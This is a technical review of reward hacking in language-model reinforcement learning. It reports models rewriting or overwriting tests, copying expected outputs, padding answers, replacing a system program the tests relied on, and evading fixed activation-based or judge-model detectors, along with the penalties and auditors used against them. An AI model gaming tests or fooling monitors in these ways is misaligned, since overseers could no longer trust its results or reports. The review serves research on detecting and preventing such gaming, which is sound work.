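$R(x,y)$ is the preference model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $A(x,y)$ is the auditor's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is genuine. Its logarithm is near zero when $A$ is close to 1 and strongly negative when $A$ is close to 0. With the default $\lambda_A$ of 0.5, an answer with $A=0.9$ loses 0.05 points and one with $A=0.1$ loses 1.15. The last term measures how far the attacker $H$ has moved from its starting model $\pi_0$. Including this term keeps the attacker's output close to normal text.

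The auditor is a small neural network. Instead of reading the answer, it reads the preference model's internal activations just before the final score, a list of 4,096 numbers. Its genuine examples are answers that people preferred, checked against a separate measure of the task. Its exploit examples come from the attacker, but some of the attacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the experimenters filter them with

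$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the attacker's answer outscores the human-preferred answer, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one in activation space with the direction from the rejected answer to the attacker's, and equals 1 when they match. $S$ is high when the attacker's answer outscores the preferred answer but lies in a different direction from the rejected one than the preferred answer does.

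At first, the auditor updates once for every five attacker updates. After 200 steps, it updates only while its average $A$ for recent attacks is above 0.5, which means the attacker is fooling it. It also keeps training on up to 1,000 earlier attacks that it failed to detect, so it does not forget old exploits while learning new ones.

When this contest ends, the experimenters freeze the auditor and train a fresh policy on

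$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, an answer with $A=0.9$ keeps 81 percent of its score and one with $A=0.2$ keeps 4 percent. The formula requires positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. The results for Llama-3.1-8B follow.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Bukharin and colleagues' retraining | Beigi and colleagues' auditing |
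|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user who is wrong (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Average summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 157 |
| Code that games the tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 36.4 | 18.4 |
| Code correct at first attempt (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 38.4 |

Auditing removed most of the unwanted behaviour and kept almost all of the gains from training, though the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. To separate the effects of the attacks and the auditor, the experimenters also retrained the preference model on their own attacker's outputs and left the auditor out. This lowered gaming to 32.3 percent, achieving nearly two thirds of the full method's reduction. The rest came from using the auditor during training.

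The auditor's accuracy is harder to judge. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassifies between 4 and 9 percent of genuine answers and exploits, and that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit with a probability of 0.79 to 0.84. Those error rates would imply a probability of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the two results must come from different test sets. A designer using such an auditor should probably assume the worse result, 0.79 to 0.84.

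### Does practice on known exploits reveal new kinds?

An attacker that has learned the known exploits is useful mainly if it also finds others. EleutherAI tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind can defeat a corresponding faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the solution really works. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds, then tested them on the other 13.

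When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35 percent of the new ones, so such an attacker can find exploits beyond its list but misses most of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in less than 5 percent. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, although a few kinds appeared only after fine-tuning.

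EleutherAI had less success with reinforcement learning. The Qwen models it trained learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, got much more hacking from larger models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, without telling them that exploits existed. They designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did, by replacing a system program that the tests relied on.

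In unfamiliar environments, the trained models cheated more often than the untrained ones, but they often stopped after trying their first idea. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of techniques rather than a general drive to get reward. If so, a trained attacker is most informative about tasks similar to those it practised on.

### What a pass establishes

A pass establishes that the attacks on the list scored below the reference solutions, by some margin, on the prompts that the red team tried. For each attack, the margin is

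$$m=R(\text{reference solution})-R(\text{attack})$$

Training can favour an exploit even when the margin is positive, because the margin is calculated from a reference solution that works, while the policy's honest attempts often fail. In the repair job with a penalty weight of 0.5, editing the tests scores about 0.53 on average and a correct repair scores close to 1, so the reward passes with a wide margin. But the policy's honest attempts average only 0.28 because most of them do not fix the bug, so training would reinforce test editing instead.

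A red team that tests only easy prompts can miss the cases where training reinforces an exploit most strongly. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, every takeover by an exploit happened on problems that the starting model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts, and none happened on problems it had solved five to seven times. On the hard problems, an accepted exploit was often one of the few rewarded answers in its GRPO group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on the easy ones.

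The number of attempts also limits what a pass can show. If a verifier rejects all of $n$ wrong answers, it could still accept up to about $3/n$ of such answers, at 95 percent confidence. For 60 wrong answers, that is 5 percent. This bound applies only to answers generated in the same way, and training searches far more widely. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs, which were small by current standards, produced 76,800 rollouts. In a run of that size, a behaviour that the policy tries once in a thousand rollouts would come up about 77 times.

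### What a pass leaves out

Most red-team searches overlook shortcuts because people wouldn't call them attacks. The repair-job reward with a penalty weight of 1 passes its attack test even though special-casing scores nearly three times as much as honest work. A trained attacker may miss shortcuts too, since Bukharin and colleagues' attacker earns no extra reward for an answer that both preference models score highly. When they trained a policy only to raise the target model's score, it often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Those answers didn't count as successful attacks, but a designer might still not want them.

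Finding shortcuts takes a different kind of search, for features that the reward favours. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates explanations of why a preference model scored one answer above another, then tests them on altered versions of the answers. From 50 scored pairs, the experimenters identified six features that policies might exploit but that would not look like attacks in a transcript, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

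Some exploits appear only after long training. *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent benchmark, reports that an agent trained against an early version of its verifier learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions until the verifier's judge model accepted wrong results. The developers fixed this by adding a check on style. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more gradual failure with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76 to 82 percent of answers before training. During training, the policy's reward rose sharply, while its score from the panel improved much less and then levelled off.

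Estimating the rate of an exploit early does not solve this. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI used a statistical method to sample exploits while they were still rare, but its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

Passing also doesn't show how much the defence harms honest work. When Ray replaced the open-source maths checker with a stricter one, the wrong acceptances disappeared, but the new checker could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, down from 90. It still accepted all 40 correct answers, though a policy that used other formats might have lost reward for correct work. Beigi and colleagues measured this harm directly and found that doubling the attacker's incentive to escape the auditor reduced gaming of the tests from 18.4 to 17.5 percent, but also reduced correct code from 38.4 to 35.8 percent, below the level ordinary training reached without an auditor.

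### What a red-team report should state

Four figures would let a reader judge how much a pass is worth.

For each attack, the report should give the average margin and the worst margin on any prompt, because the attack can win on some prompts even when the average is good. It should also give the attack's margin over the policy's average honest attempt, separately for easy and hard tasks.

For each kind of attack, the report should state how many attempts the red team made and how many the verifier could parse. Ray tested a tool-call checker that accepted none of 80 bad calls, but it had not judged any of them because it could not parse them. A single overall rate can also hide a kind of attack that the defence barely covers. When Beigi and colleagues' auditor had to transfer between code and the other two behaviours, it separated genuine answers from exploits with a probability of only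 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The search budget includes the attacker model, its instructions, the number of attempts per prompt and any training it received. Budgets vary widely. A simple search found an exploit in Ray's faulty maths and tool-call verifiers within four queries, while Bukharin and colleagues trained their attacker for about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. If the search finds nothing, the designer can plant a known exploit to check whether the attacker can find it.

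The red team should score permitted but lazy behaviours as well as attacks. Examples include special-casing, padding an answer and giving up early. It should report the highest of these lazy scores next to the average score for honest attempts. If a lazy behaviour scores higher than that average, the reward function favours it over the intended work, even if attacks score far lower than honest attempts.

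## How well do penalties suppress exploits, and what do they cost in correct work?

With an accurate detector and a large enough weight, a penalty can reduce a known exploit from most rewarded solutions to a few percent of them. Correct work then usually increases, because the exploit had been replacing it. Losses of correct work come mainly from detectors that flag legitimate solutions and verifiers that reject right answers.

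### A detector that never errs

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and returns both. It can solve the puzzle, rewrite the test so that it always passes, or change the target to a number it can reach. The experimenters compared the returned files with the originals to detect tampering and checked the arithmetic with a separate program, so they knew exactly which rollouts cheated.

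They tried penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did not learn to cheat in this game from reinforcement learning alone. It did learn after first imitating about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2 percent cheated. Without a defence, it went on to cheat in 96 percent of its final answers. The penalised reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for an honest solution}\\ 1-p & \text{for a cheat that passes the test}\\ 0 & \text{for any failure}\end{cases}$$

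Penalties $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger penalties reduced it more. The share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising.

This worked even though a detected cheat still earned more than an honest failure. A cheat earns $1-p$ every time, while an honest attempt earns the model's success rate on average. Honest attempts therefore earn more when the success rate is above 75, 50 or 25 percent, for penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. The same model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles when trained on clean data, which is just above the threshold for the smallest penalty.

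Two other defences suppressed cheating faster but did more harm to real success. One was an instruction not to modify the test. A mild version left real success at about 40 percent, while a strict version drove it to zero. A designer who tracked only the cheating rate might well have picked the strict version. The other defence, inoculation prompting, tells the model about the loophole during training and removes that information from the prompt afterwards. It also lowered real success early in training, and real success only partly recovered.

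Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the real success rate reached 78 percent. This filtering requires a reliable check of every example, but only once. It can't prevent exploits that first appear during reinforcement learning, as happened with two of the eight models in the study.

The penalties also reduced cheating on two other coding benchmarks, where the model copied expected outputs from the visible tests into its program, which they had not targeted. As the penalty rose, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 percent on LeetCode problems. The original model had cheated in only 3 percent of its passing HumanEval solutions, so the penalty undid about two thirds of the increase there. A language model judged which solutions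 cheated, and its agreement with human annotators was sometimes only moderate.

### Why a weight of 1 can be too small

Most designers have to use a detector that can make mistakes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to give a cheating score ψ, from 0 to 1, based on a model's internal activations while it writes code. The policy, Qwen3-8B, worked on competitive-programming problems and could edit both its program and the visible tests. Its reward was $R-\lambda\psi$, where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise.

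The experimenters trained for 120 steps and tested the policy on 60 other problems, with GPT-5.4 deciding which passing solutions were honest. Typical results with one version of the detector were:

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating among passing solutions (%) | Honest passes per attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

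The runs at weight 2 used a different set of training problems, on which the cheating rate without a penalty was 85.1 percent. Across all settings, weights of 2 and 10 reduced cheating from 82–91 percent of passing solutions to 1–5 percent, and honest passes rose from 5–8 percent of attempts to 27–32 percent.

The jump between weights of 0.5 and 2 follows from the reward arithmetic. A detected cheat that passes the tests gets a reward of $1-\lambda\psi$, and an honest failure with ψ near zero gets about 0. If ψ is 0.9, the cheat gets 0.55 at a weight of 0.5, 0.10 at a weight of 1, and −0.80 at a weight of 2. So at the two lower weights, a detected cheat still gets more reward than an honest failure.

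GRPO makes this worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If one of eight rollouts cheats and the other seven fail honestly and earn exactly 0, the cheating rollout's advantage is $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.65$ whether it earns 1, 0.55 or 0.10. In such a group, a penalty has no effect until it makes the cheating rollout's reward negative, which flips the advantage to −2.65. Groups with no honest successes are common on hard problems.

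At a weight of exactly 1, the outcome depends on how close the detector's scores come to 1. When the experimenters extended training to 360 steps at this weight, cheating fell to zero with their own detector but was still at 50.9 percent with a rival detector, which reads the model's activations after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. At a weight of 0.5, their own detector did worse than the rival, with cheating at 81 percent against 53 percent after 120 steps. The arithmetic does not explain this result.

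Strong penalties clearly beat no penalty, but the gain in correct programs is smaller than it appears in the table, because an honest pass only has to pass the visible tests. Under either detector's penalty, 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty. Roughly two in five honest passes failed the hidden tests.

It is harder to judge whether the penalty reduced correct work, because the comparison lacks a policy trained with the tests locked. Honest passes fell in the longer runs, from about 30 percent to 19.9 percent at a weight of 10. The drop is probably not over-avoidance caused by the heavy weight, because the runs at a weight of 1 ended at a similar 21.3 percent.

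### Penalising flagged work or discarding it

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured the harm from an inaccurate detector more directly. Their policy, Qwen3-4B, worked on medium and hard LeetCode problems and earned 3 points when its code passed the tests and 0.5 when it compiled. It could cheat by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests, which replaced the real one.

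The same team had earlier compared penalties with discarding, in which flagged rollouts contribute nothing to the training update, using three runs per method. Without a defence, the trained model cheated on about 79 percent of test answers. With an exact detector, penalties reduced this to about zero and discarding to 0.9 percent. To the team's surprise, models trained with either method programmed slightly better than those trained with the loophole closed.

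Discarding was a little worse at preventing cheating because some solutions were correct but also overwrote the test function. The detector classified these as honest, so training kept reinforcing the overwriting.

Both methods lost coding performance when detectors were less accurate, and penalties lost more. At equal detector accuracy, performance was 2.3 percentage points higher with discarding (95 percent interval 0.3 to 4.3), probably because discarding only removes a wrongly flagged honest solution from the update, while a penalty makes that solution less likely. But discarding was less reliable at preventing cheating, which rose above 20 percent in four discarding runs and only one penalty run.

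One detector in these experiments was right 90 percent of the time, with its errors placed at random. If honest attempts succeed 35 percent of the time and each flag costs 3 points, the average rewards are

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8$$

$$\text{honest work: } 0.35\times 3.5+0.65\times 0.5-0.1\times 3=1.25$$

Wong and colleagues give the same two totals. Honest work earns a higher reward on average, but a policy that solved only 20 percent of the problems would earn 0.8 whether it cheated or worked honestly. Cheating also earns more than the 0.5 given for a wrong answer that compiles, so training favours cheating in any group without a correct solution. In the earlier series, one of the three runs with this detector ended with a high rate of cheating.

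Raising the penalty to 4 would cut the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but would take another point from every honest solution that the detector wrongly flags. The alternative is to make honest work earn more reward, and the team found that adding easier problems to the training set reduced cheating.

### How much depends on the detector

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on an early version of this benchmark, reports that models trained with its best methods performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. It also warns that detectors are imperfect and that results vary between runs. The later experiments, which used ten runs per method, support this warning.

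In those experiments, Wong and colleagues used two detectors of the kind a designer might have before knowing the exploit. One was a classifier that read the policy's activations and was trained on other data. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention this loophole. The team set both to flag about 5 percent of honest work. Most runs still ended in cheating despite the penalties. Honest learning also suffered, with the policy finishing only slightly better at coding than before training when the detector was the language model, and slightly worse when it was the classifier.

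Simulated detectors that were right only 70 or 90 percent of the time, with random errors, did as well or better. A policy can learn to evade a fixed detector while still exploiting the reward, but random errors have no pattern for it to learn. A detector's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how well it will work as a penalty.

In the earlier series, by contrast, an activation classifier kept cheating at practically zero in all three penalty runs, but it had been trained on examples of this exploit and two similar ones. When the team later trained a classifier on outputs from policies that had learned this exploit, it again suppressed cheating, including in new runs.

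### Did accuracy hold in a composite reward for medical questions?

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, applied penalties to shortcuts in multiple-choice medical exams. The instructions asked the model to reason in a marked block before choosing an answer. Some responses put nothing but the answer in the block, and others did the reasoning outside it. The composite reward was

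$$R=1.0\,R_{\text{answer}}-0.5\,P_{\text{leak}}-0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both are wrong. The published formula gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, the case where the shortcut would earn reward. $P_{\text{leak}}$ is a penalty based on how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and it applies only when the similarity exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the reasoning block.

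The experimenters trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 from a broader health test. The table compares them with models trained without the penalties.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, same exam | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
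| Llama, broader test | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, same exam | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, broader test | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Accuracy held steady on the exam the models had trained for. On the broader test, Llama's accuracy fell and its violations rose, but with 200 questions a five-point difference is well within sampling error. Qwen's results look better, but the reported error ranges are so wide that they are consistent with almost any conclusion about its accuracy.

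A bigger problem is that the experimenters counted violations with much the same rules that defined the penalties, so the drop shows that the models wrote fewer stock phrases and shorter preambles, but not that they reasoned more. In a separate comparison, people preferred the trained Llama's responses to the untrained model's, but that is only weak evidence about the penalties themselves.

### Accepting wrong work and rejecting right work

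A verifier that rejects a correct answer does the same harm as a detector that flags honest work, because both take away the whole task reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares whether it is worse for a verifier to reject correct work or accept wrong work, using a task where the true reward can be calculated exactly.

The task is to explain the decisions of access-control rules. A set of rules looks at ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, and allows or blocks it. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can work out every minimal set of features that is enough to settle a decision. The true reward is based on two fractions, the share $P$ of the cited features that matter and the share $R$ of a minimal set that the model cites:

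$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Small deductions also apply for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features settle the decision, citing exactly those three gives a score of 1. Citing those three and five others gives precision $P=3/8$, recall $R=1$ and a score of 0.55.

The experimenters then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward and on seven degraded versions of it, for 150 steps each. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores for one setting, they come from two runs.

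| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 |
| No deduction for irrelevant features, first version | 0.667, 0.639 |
| No deduction for irrelevant features, second version | 0.692 |
| Only the decision counts | 0.714 |
| 5% of features misread at random | 0.821 |
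| 15% misread | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% misread | 0.641 |

The two versions without a deduction score padded explanations too highly, and the model learned to pad. In the first version's runs, the average number of cited features rose from between five and six to about eight, and the training reward ended near its maximum while the true score fell. When the reward counted only the decision, almost every rollout got the decision right, so all the rewards in a group were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

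To compare verifiers that scored too high with those that scored too low, the experimenters measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and adjusted for steps without a learning signal. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage (95 percent interval 1.7 to 7.3). The experimenters' explanation is that the policy can learn to exploit scores that are too high, whereas scores that are too low mostly leave good work unrewarded.

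The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the first padding-friendly reward shrank from 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10, and none of the explanations the experimenters tested accounted for the drop. A harsh verifier that misread 30 percent of features lowered the true score as much as the worst generous verifier did.

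Other studies disagree about which error is worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school maths problems in which randomly rejecting right answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a coding experiment with the opposite result.

The survey's explanation is that random errors and errors that a policy can trigger on purpose have different effects. Suppose that a verifier accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $r$ of right ones, at random. The average reward for a right answer exceeds the average for a wrong one by

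$$J=(1-r)-a=1-a-r$$

Both errors shrink this gap by the same amount, so in the simplest theory they slow learning equally. If $J$ falls below zero, training reinforces wrong answers. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a maths test after training with the scores reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

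Verifier errors that a policy can trigger are far more dangerous than those it can't. In an arithmetic experiment that the survey describes, the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean verifier. Rejecting right answers gives the policy no reward to exploit, which is a good reason to prefer a strict verifier when exploits are the main worry.

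### How often do strict checkers reject correct answers?

Strict checkers also reject correct answers, and researchers have measured this many times in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong maths answer, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of right ones on average. On general science questions they reject 42 to 65 percent. In one audit of 226,000 answers that such checkers had rejected, 38.5 percent were correct.

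Most of these answers fail because of wording or notation. *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer as the main cause. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers with rewritten answers that are provably equivalent to the originals, so any rejection is an error. The survey reports that four checker configurations accepted 53.8 to 95.2 percent of such rewrites.

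A checker can also enforce format strictly and still accept wrong values. One checker in *Where the Verifier Fails* allowed a fixed percentage of error, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and rejected all such answers when the correct value was smaller.

Judge models usually err by accepting wrong answers. On one maths test, a judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the same pattern and tries a compromise, in which a small language model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. This can recover correct work, but the model may also accept wrong answers that the rules had caught.

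Wrongly rejecting correct solutions may have only a modest average effect on training. In one comparison from the survey, repairing these rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. But the errors can be concentrated in hard problems. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49 percent of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest quarter. If a GRPO group contains one correct solution and the verifier rejects it, the policy learns nothing from the group, or training reinforces an exploit if another rollout uses one.

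### How far the results reach

The penalty experiments all indicate that an exploit has to earn less than an honest attempt, even a failed one. Their results seem to conflict on whether a learned detector is good enough, since the one in *HACKTRACE* held up and those of Wong and colleagues mostly failed. The training data probably explains much of this difference. Jiang and colleagues had 133,009 labelled rollouts from the same policy on the same kind of task, including more than 26,000 with shortcuts. The detectors that failed had to recognise an exploit without having seen examples of it, and a designer facing a new exploit has no examples either.

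All the policies had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the penalty runs on coding tasks lasted a few hundred steps. Larger models may find exploits that a detector's examples do not cover, as Yudelson and Ivanov's models did when they replaced a system program.

Two of the coding experiments also made cheating more likely from the start, *Countdown-Code* through the examples that the model imitated and *HACKTRACE* through a prompt to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Removing that phrase made little difference when the model could edit the tests, but when it could not, a neutral prompt reduced shortcuts from 22 percent of attempts to 0.9 percent. A penalty tested on a policy that already cheats often has thousands of examples to act on, far more than it would have for an exploit that appears once in a hundred attempts.

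## What do systems do instead once an exploit is closed?

Once a designer closes an exploit, training moves the policy towards whatever else still scores well. In published runs this has been another exploit, another quirk that a preference model scores highly, doing nothing, or a shortcut within the rules. Most of these accounts show only that one behaviour followed another. A few compare runs that differ in a single penalty, which is much better evidence that the penalty caused the change. In some cases no new behaviour replaced the blocked one.

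### Five exploits in a crystal generator

The longest chain comes from materials science. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to design crystals that are new and stable enough to exist. The model starts from random noise and produces a small block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal, choosing an element for each atom. To score a crystal, a program lets the atoms settle into a lower-energy arrangement, and a machine-learned model then estimates the energy.

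The first reward favoured crystals whose atoms moved little while settling, and the policy learned to produce crystals that did this but had implausible energies. The next reward favoured low formation energy, a crystal's energy compared with that of its separate elements. The policy shifted to fluorides, which are strongly bound, and the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14 to 91 percent over 350 training iterations. These crystals scored well, but far more stable materials made from the same elements were already known.

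The third reward therefore compared each crystal with the most stable known materials made from its elements. Materials scientists call the difference in energy the hull distance. It is positive when the known materials are more stable, and negative when the new crystal appears more stable than all of them. This reward had no upper limit, so the crystal with the lowest hull distance always came out ahead in its group. The policy settled on lithium–oxygen compounds that the energy model wrongly placed far below zero, in a region with few known materials for comparison. The team removed the incentive by limiting the stability reward to

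$$r_{\text{stab}}=-\operatorname{clip}(E_{\text{hull}},0,1)$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, so a crystal no longer gains anything from a negative hull distance.

The policy then drifted towards other compositions with few known materials, where little competition makes a hull distance near zero easy to reach. The fluorine share rose again, from 11 to 59 percent over 750 iterations. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in *DeepSeekMath*, did not stop it.

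The next fix was to leave a crystal unscored if it had fewer than 12 known materials to compare it with. An unscored crystal gets an advantage of zero and does not count towards its group's average. This ended the drift towards fluorine compounds but led to the fifth exploit. The share of unscored crystals rose from 19 to 58 percent during training, and almost all of the growth came from crystals of a single element. These were mostly common metals, such as magnesium, with their atoms stacked in a way that the metal does not normally adopt. Prakash and colleagues explain that an unscored crystal never counts against the policy, whereas a poor crystal that is scored gets a negative advantage.

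The last fix gave every single-element crystal a reward of −1 and kept the abstention rule for the others. The team also tried giving −1 to every crystal with too few comparison materials. They tested each policy on 2,500 generated crystals with a public benchmark, which counts a crystal as a success if it is new, unlike the others in the set and close to stable. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, leaves out successes with fewer than 12 comparison materials.

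| Reward | Successes | Single-element successes | Successes with enough comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 | 7 | about 263 |
| Abstain on poorly referenced crystals | 939 | 502 | about 344 |
| Penalise all poorly referenced crystals | 841 | 1 | about 811 |
| Abstain, but penalise single elements | 1,138 | 4 | about 871 |

The rewards for the second and third rows differ only in how they treat poorly referenced crystals, so the comparison is good evidence that abstaining opened the exploit. An earlier version of the reward gave the same contrast, with 528 single-element successes against 1. The training also created the behaviour. A second starting model, trained on about 20 times as much data, had no single-element successes before reinforcement learning and 104 per 1,000 crystals afterwards.

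The evidence for the first four steps is weaker because it comes from development logs and short runs to check each fix, and because several steps replaced the main reward instead of adding a penalty. It shows that each reward in the sequence had its own weakness, but it can't show that closing one exploit caused the next.

The public benchmark was a poor way to detect the problem. Under plain abstention, its success count nearly tripled because it counted the repacked metals as discoveries, while the number of successes with enough comparisons rose by less than a third. A held-out measure doesn't help if it has the same gap as the reward. The team's better check was a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that was not part of any reward. For the final policy, it agreed with the stability verdict on 20 of 22 crystals with enough comparisons.

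Penalising every poorly referenced crystal also worked, but it produced about 300 fewer successes than the final reward. Roughly 240 of those had too few comparisons to tell whether they are stable. Among crystals with enough comparisons, the penalty lost only about 60 successes, or 7 percent. How much the overall loss matters depends on how much a designer values unproven candidates.

The final reward combines the stability term with several others:

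$$r=r_{\text{pen}}+c\,[\,r_{\text{stab}}+r_{\text{creat}}-r_{\text{pen}}\,]+0.4\,r_{\text{div}}$$

Here $r_{\text{pen}}$ is −1, and $r_{\text{creat}}$ is highest for crystals that are both new and unique. The factor $c$ falls from 1 towards 0 as a composition repeats within a group, which lowers the reward towards −1. The last term rewards variety across the whole batch. When the team removed this term, the policy settled on a narrower range of elements, which the paper classes as a collapse, not an exploit.

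No sixth exploit appeared. The team had decided in advance to flag any family of poorly referenced compounds with more than 15 crystals, and the largest had 11. The result held across three training runs of an earlier version with the single-element penalty, which produced between 2 and 15 single-element successes per 1,000 crystals.

A reward with no visible exploit in one system can have one in another. The reward used to train Chemeleon2, a rival generator, has no term for the number of elements in a crystal. This mattered little in Chemeleon2, because the fixed component that turns its internal representation into atoms seldom produces single-element crystals. They made up 1 percent of its successes. When Prakash and colleagues used the same reward to train their own model, which chooses the elements directly, the share rose to 7.5 percent.

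### Closing loopholes one at a time

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made patching part of training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated sets of rules on subjects such as finance, health care and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes. In one, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving, and the airline can confiscate miles if the traveller breaks its conditions.

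The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads the rules and writes a plan. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out the consequences from written rules and assigns a score. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch in plain English and adds it to the policy's instructions. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank within the group.

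In the airline simulation, the policy proposed hidden-city ticketing without being told to look for loopholes. In this scheme, a traveller books a cheaper flight to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. Its plan was to have travellers carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final city, and keep frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. According to the matching model, the policy used the loopholes behind nine of the ten amendments on the benchmark's list.

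Liu and colleagues trained a model and compared the results with those of three methods that used the same model without training it. Each method had the same number of attempts. The table gives the average share of the listed loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations (%) | Invented rules (%) | Same rules in a fictional world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent attempts | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
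| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Prompts improved by an evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with the patches | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Training clearly outperformed the other methods only on the real regulations. On the fictional ones, it found fewer loopholes than two of the methods without training. Repeated prompting used the same growing set of patches as training and did worse on all three sets, so a list of patches alone is not enough to match training. The real loopholes are public and may have been in the model's pretraining data. That can't explain training's lead, because the prompted versions would have had the same knowledge, but it makes 61 percent a poor estimate of how often a policy would find a loophole that nobody has described.

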